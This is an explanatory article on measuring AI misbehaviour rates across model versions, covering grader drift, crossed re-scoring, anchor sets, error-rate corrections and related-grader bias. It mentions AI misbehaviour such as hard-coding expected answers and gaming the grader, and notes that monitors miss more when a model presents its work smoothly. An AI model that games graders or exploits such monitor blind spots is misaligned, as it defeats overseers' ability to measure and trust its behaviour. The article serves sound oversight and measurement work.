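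The worked example uses MLE-Bench, a test built from machine-learning competitions. Between version 3-A and version 4-B, a week apart in February 2026, the maintainers raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes and made the processor and memory settings configurable. A model may produce better work with more time, so someone who tested an old model before the update and a new model after it could mistake the effect of the longer time limit for an improvement in the model.

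Running either the old model on the new version or the new model on the old one repairs such a comparison. In the example's illustrative scores, GPT-4o gets 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 gets 95.5% on version 4, a gap of 4.6 points. Running GPT-4o on version 4 gives 92.0%, which reduces the gap to 3.5 points. Running GPT-5 on version 3 gives 94.0%, which makes the gap 3.1 points. The two repairs can give different gaps without either being wrong, because extra time may help one model more than the other. With standard errors of 4 to 7 points, none of these gaps would be distinguishable from noise, and Inspect Evals advises treating differences of that size as noise.

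System cards usually give the same information in prose, where it is easier to miss. Below the results of the coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, Anthropic warned against comparing them with those in earlier cards, because it had trained a new attacker. This warning serves the same purpose as a new version number. In the same card, Anthropic described its behavioural audit as the same version it had used for Mythos Preview, although the number of scenarios had grown from about 1,150 to about 1,300. Comparing audit results within one card is safer, because Anthropic ran the audit on each model it compared.

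A version number records only the changes that somebody noticed and judged important. If a supplier updates a hosted grader model without notice, the test's code and version number stay the same. The number also wouldn't change if a reviewer gradually became stricter. A developer that tracks misbehaviour could still adopt the scheme for its whole pipeline and raise the number whenever any of the nine items changes.

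Both repairs require running a model again, which can be expensive. For rates that come from training transcripts, it would mean repeating part of the training run. Changes to the definition, the grader, the threshold, the human review or the unit are much cheaper to undo, because they happen after the model has finished. Anyone who has kept the old transcripts can score them again under the new rules.

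## Testing whether the grader changed

A developer that has kept its old transcripts can measure how much of a gap comes from the grader by scoring both models' transcripts with both the old and the new grader, a method called crossed re-scoring. This gives four flagged rates, two for each model. A difference between one model's two rates can come only from the grader. When the same grader scores both models, any difference between their rates can come only from the transcripts or from how that grader treats them.

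### Crossed re-scoring step by step

1. Keep a random sample of the old transcripts, including everything the old grader could read. Keep the old grader too, with its model version, prompt, threshold and settings.
2. Run the old grader on the old transcripts again. If it doesn't roughly reproduce the published rate, either the grader has already changed or the records are incomplete.
3. Score the old transcripts with the new grader, and the new transcripts with both graders. If people review the flags, mix all four sets together and hide which model and grader each flag came from.
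4. Enter the four rates in a table, and count the transcripts on which the two graders disagree.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Old grader | New grader | Effect of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's transcripts | 2.0% | 3.1% | +1.1 points |
| New model's transcripts | 2.4% | 3.6% | +1.2 points |
| Effect of the transcripts | +0.4 points | +0.5 points | |

The two system cards give only the rates, 2.0% and 3.6%, which differ by 1.6 points. The table shows that 1.1 to 1.2 of those points come from the change in grader and 0.4 to 0.5 from the difference in transcripts.

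The split of the 1.6-point increase between the grader and the transcripts depends on which is changed first. Changing the grader first raises the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%, and changing the transcripts then raises it to 3.6%, which attributes 1.1 points to the grader and 0.5 to the transcripts. Changing the transcripts first raises the rate to 2.4%, which attributes 0.4 points to the transcripts and the remaining 1.2 to the grader.

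They differ because a grader's effect depends on which transcripts it grades. With one kind of task and the same error rates for both models, the effect of the transcripts is (θ₂ − θ₁)(s − f), so the same change in behaviour produces a larger gap under a grader that better separates bad transcripts from clean ones. For example, true rates of 2.0% and 2.625% would produce this table if the old grader had a sensitivity of about 65% and a false-positive rate of 0.72%, and the new one had 81.5% and 1.5%. The true rise would be about 0.6 points, which is more than either grader shows. Other values fit the table equally well, and even an unchanged grader may have different error rates on the two models.

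It is best to report both splits. The averages, 1.15 and 0.45 points, are a reasonable summary here because the two splits are close. If the new grader raised the rate on one model's transcripts and lowered it on the other's, averaging would hide that difference, which would be the most important result.

The 0.4 to 0.5 points also can't be read as a change in behaviour, because the new transcripts may include a larger share of the tasks in which both models misbehave.

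Sampling error matters more once the gap is split into the part due to the grader and the part due to the transcripts. With 10,000 independent transcripts per model, the published gap of 1.6 points has a z-score of about 6.9. The part due to the transcripts has a z-score of only about 1.9 with the old grader and 2.0 with the new one, so the evidence that the new model's transcripts are any worse is borderline.

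The grader's effect is easier to measure, because both graders score the same transcripts and only their disagreements add noise. Suppose the new grader flags 150 old transcripts that the old grader passed, and passes 40 that the old grader flagged. That is a net increase of 110 flags, with a standard error of about 14 (the square root of 190), so z is about 8. Those 190 transcripts are also the most useful ones for people to read. These counts show that the new grader flags more, but people have to read the transcripts to find out whether it catches more misbehaviour or raises more false alarms.

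A language model can give different verdicts on the same transcript, so some disagreement would occur even if the grader had not changed. Running each grader twice on the same few hundred transcripts shows how much disagreement to expect from this variation.

### What a new model version does to a grader

The most common change to a grader is probably a newer version of the model behind it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had adjacent versions of three openly available models (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2) score the same machine-learning research proposals. This is equivalent to one row of the crossed table. They froze the proposals and the model weights, so a difference in scores had to come from the judge or from randomness in its answers.

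The 348 proposals came from conference submissions, and human reviewers had rated their soundness and identified defects. The researchers set aside 48 as anchors, some chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. The researchers committed to their main tests before collecting each stage's scores.

Their model of a judge is

score = g(w · z + b)

where z stands for the judge's assessments of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each criterion, b for a constant offset, and g for the step that turns the total into a score. A new version can change any of these, with different consequences.

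- If b changes, every proposal moves up or down the judge's internal scale together. This is a shifted origin.
- If w changes, some pairs of proposals swap places. This is a changed order, and no formula that converts old scores into new ones can reproduce it, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different scores.
- If g flattens, different proposals get the same score. This is lost resolution.

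The main change in Qwen was a shift in the origin of its grading scale. The new version was more lenient by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.33 on a separate pool of 220 proposals. It also separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old version.

Gemma's ordering of the proposals changed between versions. The new version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the pool, where the 95% interval included zero. The pool average was small because the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

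Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its scores barely distinguished one proposal from another. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, so a developer that spot-checked them could have missed the problem. When asked to list defects without scoring, Mistral also found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones.

To test whether the gap arose because the new versions knew more, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical fact sheets about the proposals. The gap hardly narrowed, and irrelevant fact sheets in the same format had at least as much effect as the real ones.

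The results show that newer judges are not always stricter, but three pairs are too few to show whether they are usually stricter or more lenient. A newer version may not be more accurate either. Zhang and Yang report that an earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), found a robust gain in accuracy at only one step, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

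### From scored proposals to flagged transcripts

Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version of the judge with about 200 calls before anyone relies on it. The test checks first whether scores have become too coarse to separate transcripts, then whether their order has changed, then whether they have all shifted up or down, because each problem has a different remedy. Their thresholds don't suit rare misbehaviour. One warning sign is that more than half of all scores are the same, but when 2% of transcripts are bad, a correct grader calls the other 98% "clean" and would show this sign too. Another is that the two versions put more than 10% of anchors on opposite sides of a cut-off. This could miss a complete change in what gets flagged, because two graders that each flag 2% of transcripts could flag entirely different ones and disagree on only 4%.

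The three failures do have equivalents for yes-or-no flags.

| Failure | What it looks like in flags | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | The new grader flags known bad and known clean transcripts at similar rates | Do not use the new grader |
| Changed order | It drops many of the old flags and adds many others, beyond the noise from repeated runs | Score both models' transcripts with one grader, or keep the old grader |
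| Shifted origin | It keeps nearly all the old flags and adds more, or drops some and adds hardly any | Adjust the threshold on anchors |

In the worked example, a pure shift would have added 110 flags and dropped none. The actual change added 150 and dropped 40 of the original 200, which suggests that the order also changed, unless repeated runs of one grader produce similar turnover.

Adjusting the threshold requires a grader that gives a score, and it corrects averages better than individual verdicts. When Zhang and Yang fitted a linear correction for Qwen on 40 proposals from the pool, it typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. But even a correction fitted on the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores shifted. Such a correction may be good enough for estimating a rate, but not for choosing which transcripts to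 investigate.

The sizes of these shifts don't carry over to misbehaviour, because the study used scores for quality, whereas a misbehaviour grader flags rare cases at one end of a scale. If its scores followed a bell curve and it flagged the top 2%, a shift of 0.31 standard deviations towards strictness would raise the flagged rate to about 4.1%, and the same shift towards leniency would lower it to about 0.9%. Real misbehaviour scores mostly bunch near zero, so the effect could be much smaller or larger. Gemma's results also suggest that the average shift can be a poor guide to shifts at the extremes.

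The failure can also depend on the material being graded. The Mistral pair that lost resolution on proposals kept it on 48 code-review items, where the new version was only more lenient. Developers therefore have to test a new grader on their own transcripts. The method carries over to other material, as does the finding that an upgrade can change a grader in ways the average score doesn't show.

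### Prompts and settings

A grader can also change while its model stays the same. The closest evidence comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which tested judges that read transcripts of AI agents and decide whether the behaviour was safe under a written policy. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise from repeated runs. For three of the four main judges, the rewrite that reversed the most verdicts only moved the policy's exceptions to the front. Switching from strict to lenient wording reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

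These percentages would probably be lower for ordinary transcripts, because the study deliberately included many ambiguous cases. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no reversals beyond noise when the meaning stayed the same. Still, someone who tidies up a grader's prompt can't assume that the flagged rate will stay the same.

More detailed instructions can change which mistakes a grader makes, even if it makes the same number. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers to 600 very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the models' marking errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long one, while accuracy barely changed.

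Suppose a judge makes 35 errors in 1,000 answers under either prompt. At 81.3% leniency, it accepts about 22 more answers than it should on balance, and at 52.4% the excess is about 2. The reported share of correct answers falls by 2 percentage points even though the answers are the same and the judge is equally accurate.

Redesigning a grader's prompt can change both how many real cases it misses and how many it flags wrongly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an AI-written medical note leaves out something from the consultation. Rewording the prompt changed how readily judges raised a flag, but didn't make them usefully better at finding omissions. Two methods that listed the facts and checked each one against the note did help. The first caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete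 ones, while the second caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 10% of notes had omissions, the first method would flag 4.9% of all notes and the second 9.3%. A grader looking for things a model failed to report, such as a failed test, could have similar problems.

Evidence is mixed on whether a grader's reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, affects its grading. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that low and medium effort gave the same accuracy and leniency. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with reference grades rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest setting. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro about four times as much reasoning changed ten of its 200 verdicts, but the changes cancelled out and its agreement stayed at 0.84. A wide change in the setting may therefore matter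 for one model and not for another, and the setting is easy to include in a crossed re-scoring.

### Anchor sets

Crossed re-scoring is useful when a developer knows that the grader has changed, but a hosted model can change without notice. The developer can also keep an anchor set, which is a fixed set of transcripts with trusted human labels, and have the grader score it again after every known change and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones.

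*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this idea in a monitor for companies that use a language model as a judge to score their product's answers. When the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, because their text and human labels are fixed. If the judge's scores for the anchors move away from the human labels by more than chance allows, the judge must have changed.

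The monitor has two alarms, one for a fall in the scores of new answers and one for a change in the anchor scores. The following rule identifies the cause of an alarm.

- If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off, the judge has changed. This holds even if the product alarm went off first, as long as the anchor alarm followed within a set number of answers (300 in Li's main setting).
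- If only the product alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes later than that, the product has got worse.

When both alarms go off close together, the rule is to attribute them to the judge, because its scores for the product are no longer trustworthy. The product may also have got worse, but checking that requires scoring it again with a judge that hasn't changed.

Li tested the monitor on assistant responses that people had already rated. Partway through each stream of 1,200 responses, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one scored for every five responses, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, taking a median of about 500 responses. On a second dataset, of summaries, it detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one scored for every 20 responses, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on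 each dataset.

The monitor never flagged the product after this switch, partly because its product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. A stricter prompt was a harder test because it also lowers the product's scores. The monitor correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant responses and in all 120 on the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more.

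Li also tried a simpler method that runs a z-test on recent anchor scores after every new score. Because it tests so often, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on the summaries. Li's alarm instead places an imaginary bet on each anchor that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the total winnings are unlikely ever to grow large, so large winnings are evidence of a change. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false anchor alarm at or below 10%, however often someone checks.

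Smaller anchor sets can be enough to detect large changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared versions of models that mark school essays and found that all five version changes shifted how harshly the models marked, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. Calibrating against human-marked essays almost entirely removed the false 133-point decline that one change would have caused in a group's average score.

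A yes-or-no flag carries less information than an essay mark, and anchors are harder to choose when misbehaviour is rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a random set of 200 transcripts will usually contain no bad ones, so a developer has to include them deliberately, for instance by using 100 bad transcripts and 100 clean ones. If the grader's sensitivity then falls from 80% to 40%, it will flag about 40 of the bad anchors instead of 80, which is easy to see.

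A rise in the false-positive rate is much harder to detect this way. An increase from 0.05% to 0.10% was enough to produce the earlier false gap (z = 7.4), but on 100 clean anchors it would raise the expected number of false flags only from 0.05 to 0.1. Detecting it takes tens of thousands of mostly clean transcripts, which is too many for people to label. Crossed re-scoring works at that scale because it can show that one grader flags more than the other without labels. Both the anchors and the large unlabelled sample are therefore worth keeping.

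### When something is missing

Providers retire models, sometimes at short notice. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones.

If the old grader is no longer available, a developer can still score the old transcripts with the new one. In the example, this gives 3.1%. Given the published rates of 2.0% and 3.6%, that attributes 1.1 points of the increase to the grader and 0.5 to the transcripts. The developer can't check that the old grader still reproduces 2.0%, or calculate the other split, which requires scoring the new transcripts with the old grader. To prepare for a grader's retirement, a developer can download the weights of a second grader and use it to score a sample of transcripts from every model. The second grader will still be available for later comparisons.

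If the old transcripts are gone but the old grader still works, it can score the new transcripts. That gives 2.4%, which attributes 0.4 points of the difference to the transcripts and 1.2 to the grader. This relies on the old grader being unchanged, which is hard to check without old transcripts or saved anchor scores. If both the old grader and the old transcripts are gone, the two published rates alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

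Keeping only the flagged transcripts saves space but gives a misleading answer. In the example, the developer would have only the 200 transcripts that the old grader flagged. The new grader would pass 40 of them and appear more lenient, because the developer would have deleted the 150 extra transcripts that it would have flagged. A random sample of all transcripts avoids this problem. If the developer keeps flagged transcripts at a higher rate, they need to record that rate so they can weight them correctly.

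Old transcripts can also lack information that the new grader uses, such as the model's reasoning text, so the grader has less information about one model than the other. Removing that information from both sets of transcripts makes the comparison fairer, but it no longer tests the grader exactly as the developer uses it.

Anchors become less useful as the models and tasks change. Gemma's shift was about a third as large on the wider pool as on the anchors, so the anchors overstated it. Anchors can also understate a shift. When Zhang and Yang tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as judges, the newer version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the pool. The two versions fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of proposals in the anchors and 33% in the pool. Anchors can reveal that a grader has changed, but a random sample of current transcripts gives a better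 estimate of how much the change affects the published rate.

Replacing all the anchors at once would break the link with earlier measurements. It is safer to add recent transcripts while the current grader is still in use, score the old and new anchors with it, and only then retire the old ones. People's standards can also change, and Li notes that if people would no longer assign the same labels, a growing gap between the judge and those labels is weaker evidence that the judge has drifted. Having people relabel a few old anchors without seeing the original labels would show whether their standards have changed.

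To handle changes in definitions, Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes attaching a version number to every scored record and noting which earlier category each new category came from. If a developer splits "gaming the grader" into two categories, it can then combine them again when comparing with older results. This works only if the two new categories together cover the same cases as the old one, which the developer can check by re-scoring a sample of old transcripts.

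## Correcting for a grader that errs differently on each model

Using the same grader for both models rules out a change of grader as the explanation for a gap in their misbehaviour rates, but the grader can still make different mistakes on each model's transcripts. One model may write in its reasoning that it will hard-code the expected answers, while another does the same thing and describes it as simplifying the code. A grader that relies on the wording will catch the first model more often. Transcript length can matter too, because one bad action is easier to miss among 300 steps than among 20. Language can also matter if the grader is less accurate in some languages than in others.

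*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far surface features sway a judge. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had ranked and rewrote them so that the worse answer was, for example, longer, better formatted or more confident, while trying to keep the substance the same. When the worse answer was longer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 11% of its originally correct verdicts and o4-mini reversed 30.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 22% when the worse answer was better formatted and 6% when it was more confident. Some of these reversals are noise, because across all 12 kinds of change Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned 384 correct verdicts into wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones. These are older models choosing the better of two answers, so the percentages don't carry over to misbehaviour flags.

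### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate on a model can work back from the flagged rate to the true rate. The identity p = θs + (1 − θ)f is the same as p = f + θ(s − f), which rearranges to

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Subtracting f removes the flags the grader would raise even if the model never misbehaved. Dividing by s − f then scales up the remainder to account for the misbehaviour the grader misses. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

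Suppose a grader flags 2.0% of the transcripts from each of two models, A and B, and has a 1% false-positive rate on both. Model B presents its work more smoothly, so the grader catches a smaller share of its misbehaviour.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate (p) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity (s) | 90% | 60% |
| Corrected rate | 0.010 / 0.89 = 1.1% | 0.010 / 0.59 = 1.7% |
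| Bad transcripts missed per 10,000 | 11 | 68 |

Model B misbehaves about one and a half times as often as Model A, and the raw rates hide this completely.

The table treats s and f as known. In practice people have to estimate them from a calibration set, which is a set of transcripts that both people and the grader have labelled. That adds uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

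[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of transcripts graded, m₀ the number of clean transcripts in the calibration set and m₁ the number of bad ones. Suppose the developer grades 100,000 transcripts per model, and people label 2,000 clean and 100 bad transcripts from each model. The standard errors are about 0.25 points for Model A and 0.40 for Model B. The corrected gap is 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.5, so 4,200 labels are not enough to show that the models differ. Increasing the clean labels to 10,000 per model narrows the interval to about 0.1 to 1.1.

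Labels on clean transcripts matter so much here because nearly all the transcripts are clean. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labels between clean and bad transcripts to make the interval as short as possible. By their variance formula, the best division in this example is about 29 clean transcripts for every bad one for Model A, and about 12 for Model B.

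The bad transcripts used to measure the grader's sensitivity have to come from a random sample, a different detection method, or episodes in which someone deliberately induced the misbehaviour. If they come only from the grader's own flags, its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Induced cases are the easiest to collect, but they may be easier to catch than natural ones.

### A shared correction with the wrong sign

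Fiedler shows that applying the grader's error rates on the old model to the new one can give badly wrong results, although it would halve the labelling work.

Fiedler's main measure of a grader is Youden's J, which is s − f. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags bad and clean transcripts equally often. ΔJ, the difference in J between two models, measures how much better the grader works on one than the other. In the worked example, J is 0.89 for Model A and 0.59 for Model B, so ΔJ is 0.30.

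When both models share one set of error rates, f cancels out and the corrected gap is just the raw gap divided by J:

θ₂ − θ₁ = (p₂ − p₁) / J

A shared correction with a positive J therefore can't reverse the order of two models. If different error rates have given the raw gap the wrong sign, the correction keeps that sign and makes the gap larger.

This happened in Fiedler's study of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The judges graded correctness rather than misbehaviour, so sensitivity here means the share of correct answers that a judge accepts. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The true labels came from the answer key, and Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used error rates measured on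 Qwen alone, as if Qwen were an existing model with labels and Gemma a new one without any.

On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

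| Biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered estimate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model. The shared correction made that false gap 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals still excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful, because dividing by a J near zero magnifies every uncertainty.

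In biology the intervals for ΔJ excluded zero, so anyone who checked them would have had a warning. On the mathematics questions there was no such warning, because J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and the intervals for ΔJ included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when it was actually ahead by 0.3 points, and the intervals for both of these corrected gaps excluded zero. Fiedler concludes that an interval for ΔJ that includes zero is necessary for sharing a calibration but not sufficient.

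Simulations with a true gap of 5 points show the same mechanism. With J at 0.3 for one model, the shared correction became more biased as ΔJ grew. By a ΔJ of 0.3, it was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. When Fiedler held ΔJ at only 0.05 and varied J, the shared correction's intervals missed the true gap too often even at moderate values of J.

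J is less informative about rare misbehaviour than about the accuracy of answers. Fiedler derives the error in a corrected rate that borrows another model's error rates. In the notation used here it is

[θΔs + (1 − θ)Δf] / J

where Δs and Δf are the differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate between the two models, and J is the one borrowed. Accuracy in the biology and mathematics tests was above 70%, so differences in s mattered most. When only 0.1% of transcripts are bad, a difference of 30 points in sensitivity does no more harm than a difference of 0.03 points in the false-positive rate.

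For the same reason, ΔJ can be zero when the comparison is badly wrong. Suppose s is 90% and f is 1% on the old model, and both are half a percentage point higher on the new one, so J is 0.89 for both models. If each model has a true rate of 0.1%, the flagged rates are about 1.1% and 1.6%. A correction that uses the old model's error rates for both estimates the true rates as 0.1% and 0.66%. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates alongside J. For rare misbehaviour, the false-positive rate is the first one to check.

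### When one calibration can serve two models

Lee and colleagues appear more optimistic about reusing a calibration. They show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the true rate differs between the calibration set and the test transcripts, provided that s and f are the same in both. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the test set and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range.

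*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this advantage, though it proposes a different method that calibrates a judge's continuous scores instead of its yes-or-no verdicts. Under similar shifts, the Rogan–Gladen correction had an average bias of less than 0.7 percentage points, while the score-based method's bias reached 14 points. When the calibration set matched the test set, however, the score-based method needed far fewer labels for the same precision.

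This property is useful when misbehaviour is rare, because half the calibration set can be bad transcripts, like the anchor set described earlier, even if only one transcript in a thousand is bad in practice. But it covers only changes in how often a model misbehaves, whereas Fiedler's failures came from a change in how well the judge could recognise right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could alter the judge's error rates, and suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the results.

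It is less clear how often the assumption fails in practice. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 90 combinations of a judge and a pair of AI agents. The raw verdicts misstated the difference between the two agents by 4.3 points on average and 13.1 at most, but the judge's errors differed significantly between the agents in only 10 of the 90. Even so, calibrating a judge on one agent and applying the correction to another raised the average error to 6.7 points and was worse than no correction in 58% of cases.

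The study attributes the increase in error to a judge whose error rates differ between agents, and not only to the noise that a correction adds. The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive, because a judge with equal error rates would also have met the preregistered criterion, and one of the study's two intervals for the increase narrowly includes zero. Under either explanation, the raw rates with a warning may be closer to the truth than a borrowed correction, unless labels from both models show similar error rates.

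### Prediction-powered estimates

Another approach starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make them more precise. People label a random sample of one model's transcripts, and the grader scores both that sample and everything else. The prediction-powered estimate is

θ = (share of bad transcripts in the labelled sample) + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

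The weight λ depends on how well the grader's flags predict the human labels. Suppose people review a sample of 2,000 transcripts from Model A and find misbehaviour in 1.2% of them. The grader flags 2.2% of this sample but 2.0% of all Model A's transcripts, so the sample probably contains slightly more misbehaviour than the full set. For this grader the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 1.2% + 0.5 × (2.0% − 2.2%) = 1.1%.

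With 2,000 random labels and 100,000 graded transcripts, the standard error for Model A would be about 0.18 points. Ignoring the grader and counting the bad transcripts in the labelled sample would give 0.24 points, and using the same labels for a Rogan–Gladen correction would give 0.27. The correction does worse than ignoring the grader because the false-positive rate is almost as high as the true rate of bad transcripts. Lee and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in real data. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat human labels alone.

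According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), prediction-powered methods outperform the correction most when J is small. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels instead of dividing by a number close to zero. In Fiedler's biology test, only this approach favoured the right model with both judges, although it put the lead at about three times its true size.

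Prediction-powered estimates can't reuse labels from one model on another. The labelled transcripts have to come from the model under test and have roughly the same mix as its other transcripts, because a sample with too many bad ones biases the estimate. Fiedler also shows that adapting the method to share labels between models turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the same division by J. So prediction-powered estimates are the better choice when a developer can label random transcripts from both models and the misbehaviour isn't very rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, 2,000 random transcripts contain only about two bad ones, which is too few for either method.

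### Labelling rare misbehaviour

For a behaviour this rare, even a false-positive rate f of 0.01% would make the measured rate about a tenth higher than the true rate. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.01%, people would have to confirm that about 30,000 transcripts are clean, and the grader would have to flag none of them. If f were exactly 0.01%, the chance of no false flags among n clean transcripts would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. A single false flag would raise the requirement to about 47,000 transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, 30,000 transcripts take 2,500 hours, and the work has to be repeated for each model because f can differ between them.

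Reading every flagged transcript takes much less work. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts with a true rate of 0.1%, the grader raised 100 flags, of which 80 were correct. Reviewers who read those 100 transcripts can discard the 20 false alarms without estimating f. They should not know which model produced each transcript, because people can also be harsher on one model than another.

The confirmed rate of 0.08% is a lower limit on the true rate in that sample, because it leaves out the misbehaviour that the grader missed. Reviewers can look for missed cases in a random sample of the 99,900 unflagged transcripts. The grader missed 20 in this example, so a random sample of 3,000 has only about a 45% chance of including at least one. If reviewers find none, the 95% upper limit on the rate among unflagged transcripts is 0.1%, or about 100 missed cases. The true rate could then be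 anywhere from 0.08% to 0.18%.

Two models with 80 confirmed flags each could therefore have true misbehaviour rates that differ by more than a factor of two. Checking the flags removes differences in the false-positive rate from the comparison, but not the differences in sensitivity that separated Models A and B.

Reviewers can narrow the range by looking where missed cases are most likely. They can read the transcripts that scored just below the threshold, if the grader gives scores, or run a second grader with a much looser prompt. Suppose the second grader flags 1,000 more transcripts, which include 15 of the 20 missed cases. Reading all 1,000 would raise the confirmed rate from 0.08% to 0.095%. If reviewers read only some of them, they need to weight what they find by the fraction they read. They should still sample the remaining 98,900 at random, because both graders may overlook the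 same kind of misbehaviour. Reading transcripts can't reveal misbehaviour that leaves no trace in them, and a change in training can make such misbehaviour more common.

### Related graders and panels

Developers often use one of their own models as the grader, which may score related models too generously. For example, Anthropic had Opus 4.7 score how well several Claude models, including Opus 4.7 itself, followed the document that describes the character Anthropic intends Claude to have. Opus 4.8 scored best, or statistically tied for best, on all 15 dimensions. Anthropic warned that a model may get higher scores because it reasons like its grader, but didn't think this explained much of Opus 4.8's result.

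A grader that shares a model's blind spots would have a lower sensitivity on that model, as with Model B. If its sensitivity is equally reduced on two successive models, this distorts a comparison between them less than a comparison with another company's model. But whether a grader is related to a model is a poor guide to the direction of its error. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B accepted 75% of the correct answers from its older relative Gemma 3 and 98% of those from Qwen. Mistral Large, which is related to neither, also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers. Labels on each model's outputs would reveal such a difference, whatever its cause.

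Another safeguard is to use graders from several developers. The Opus 4.8 card includes results from Petri 3.0, an open-source behavioural audit that the non-profit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran on models from several companies, using 346 scenarios. Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every transcript, and the published figure is the average of the three scores. Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-aligned publicly accessible model on nearly all of the six measures.

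Averaging the three judges' scores limits the effect of any one judge's bias towards related models. If Opus 4.7 scored Claude models 0.6 points too favourably on a ten-point scale and the other two judges were unbiased, the average would be off by 0.2. Publishing each judge's scores separately would show whether the ranking depended on Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also conducted the simulated conversations, which could be another source of bias.

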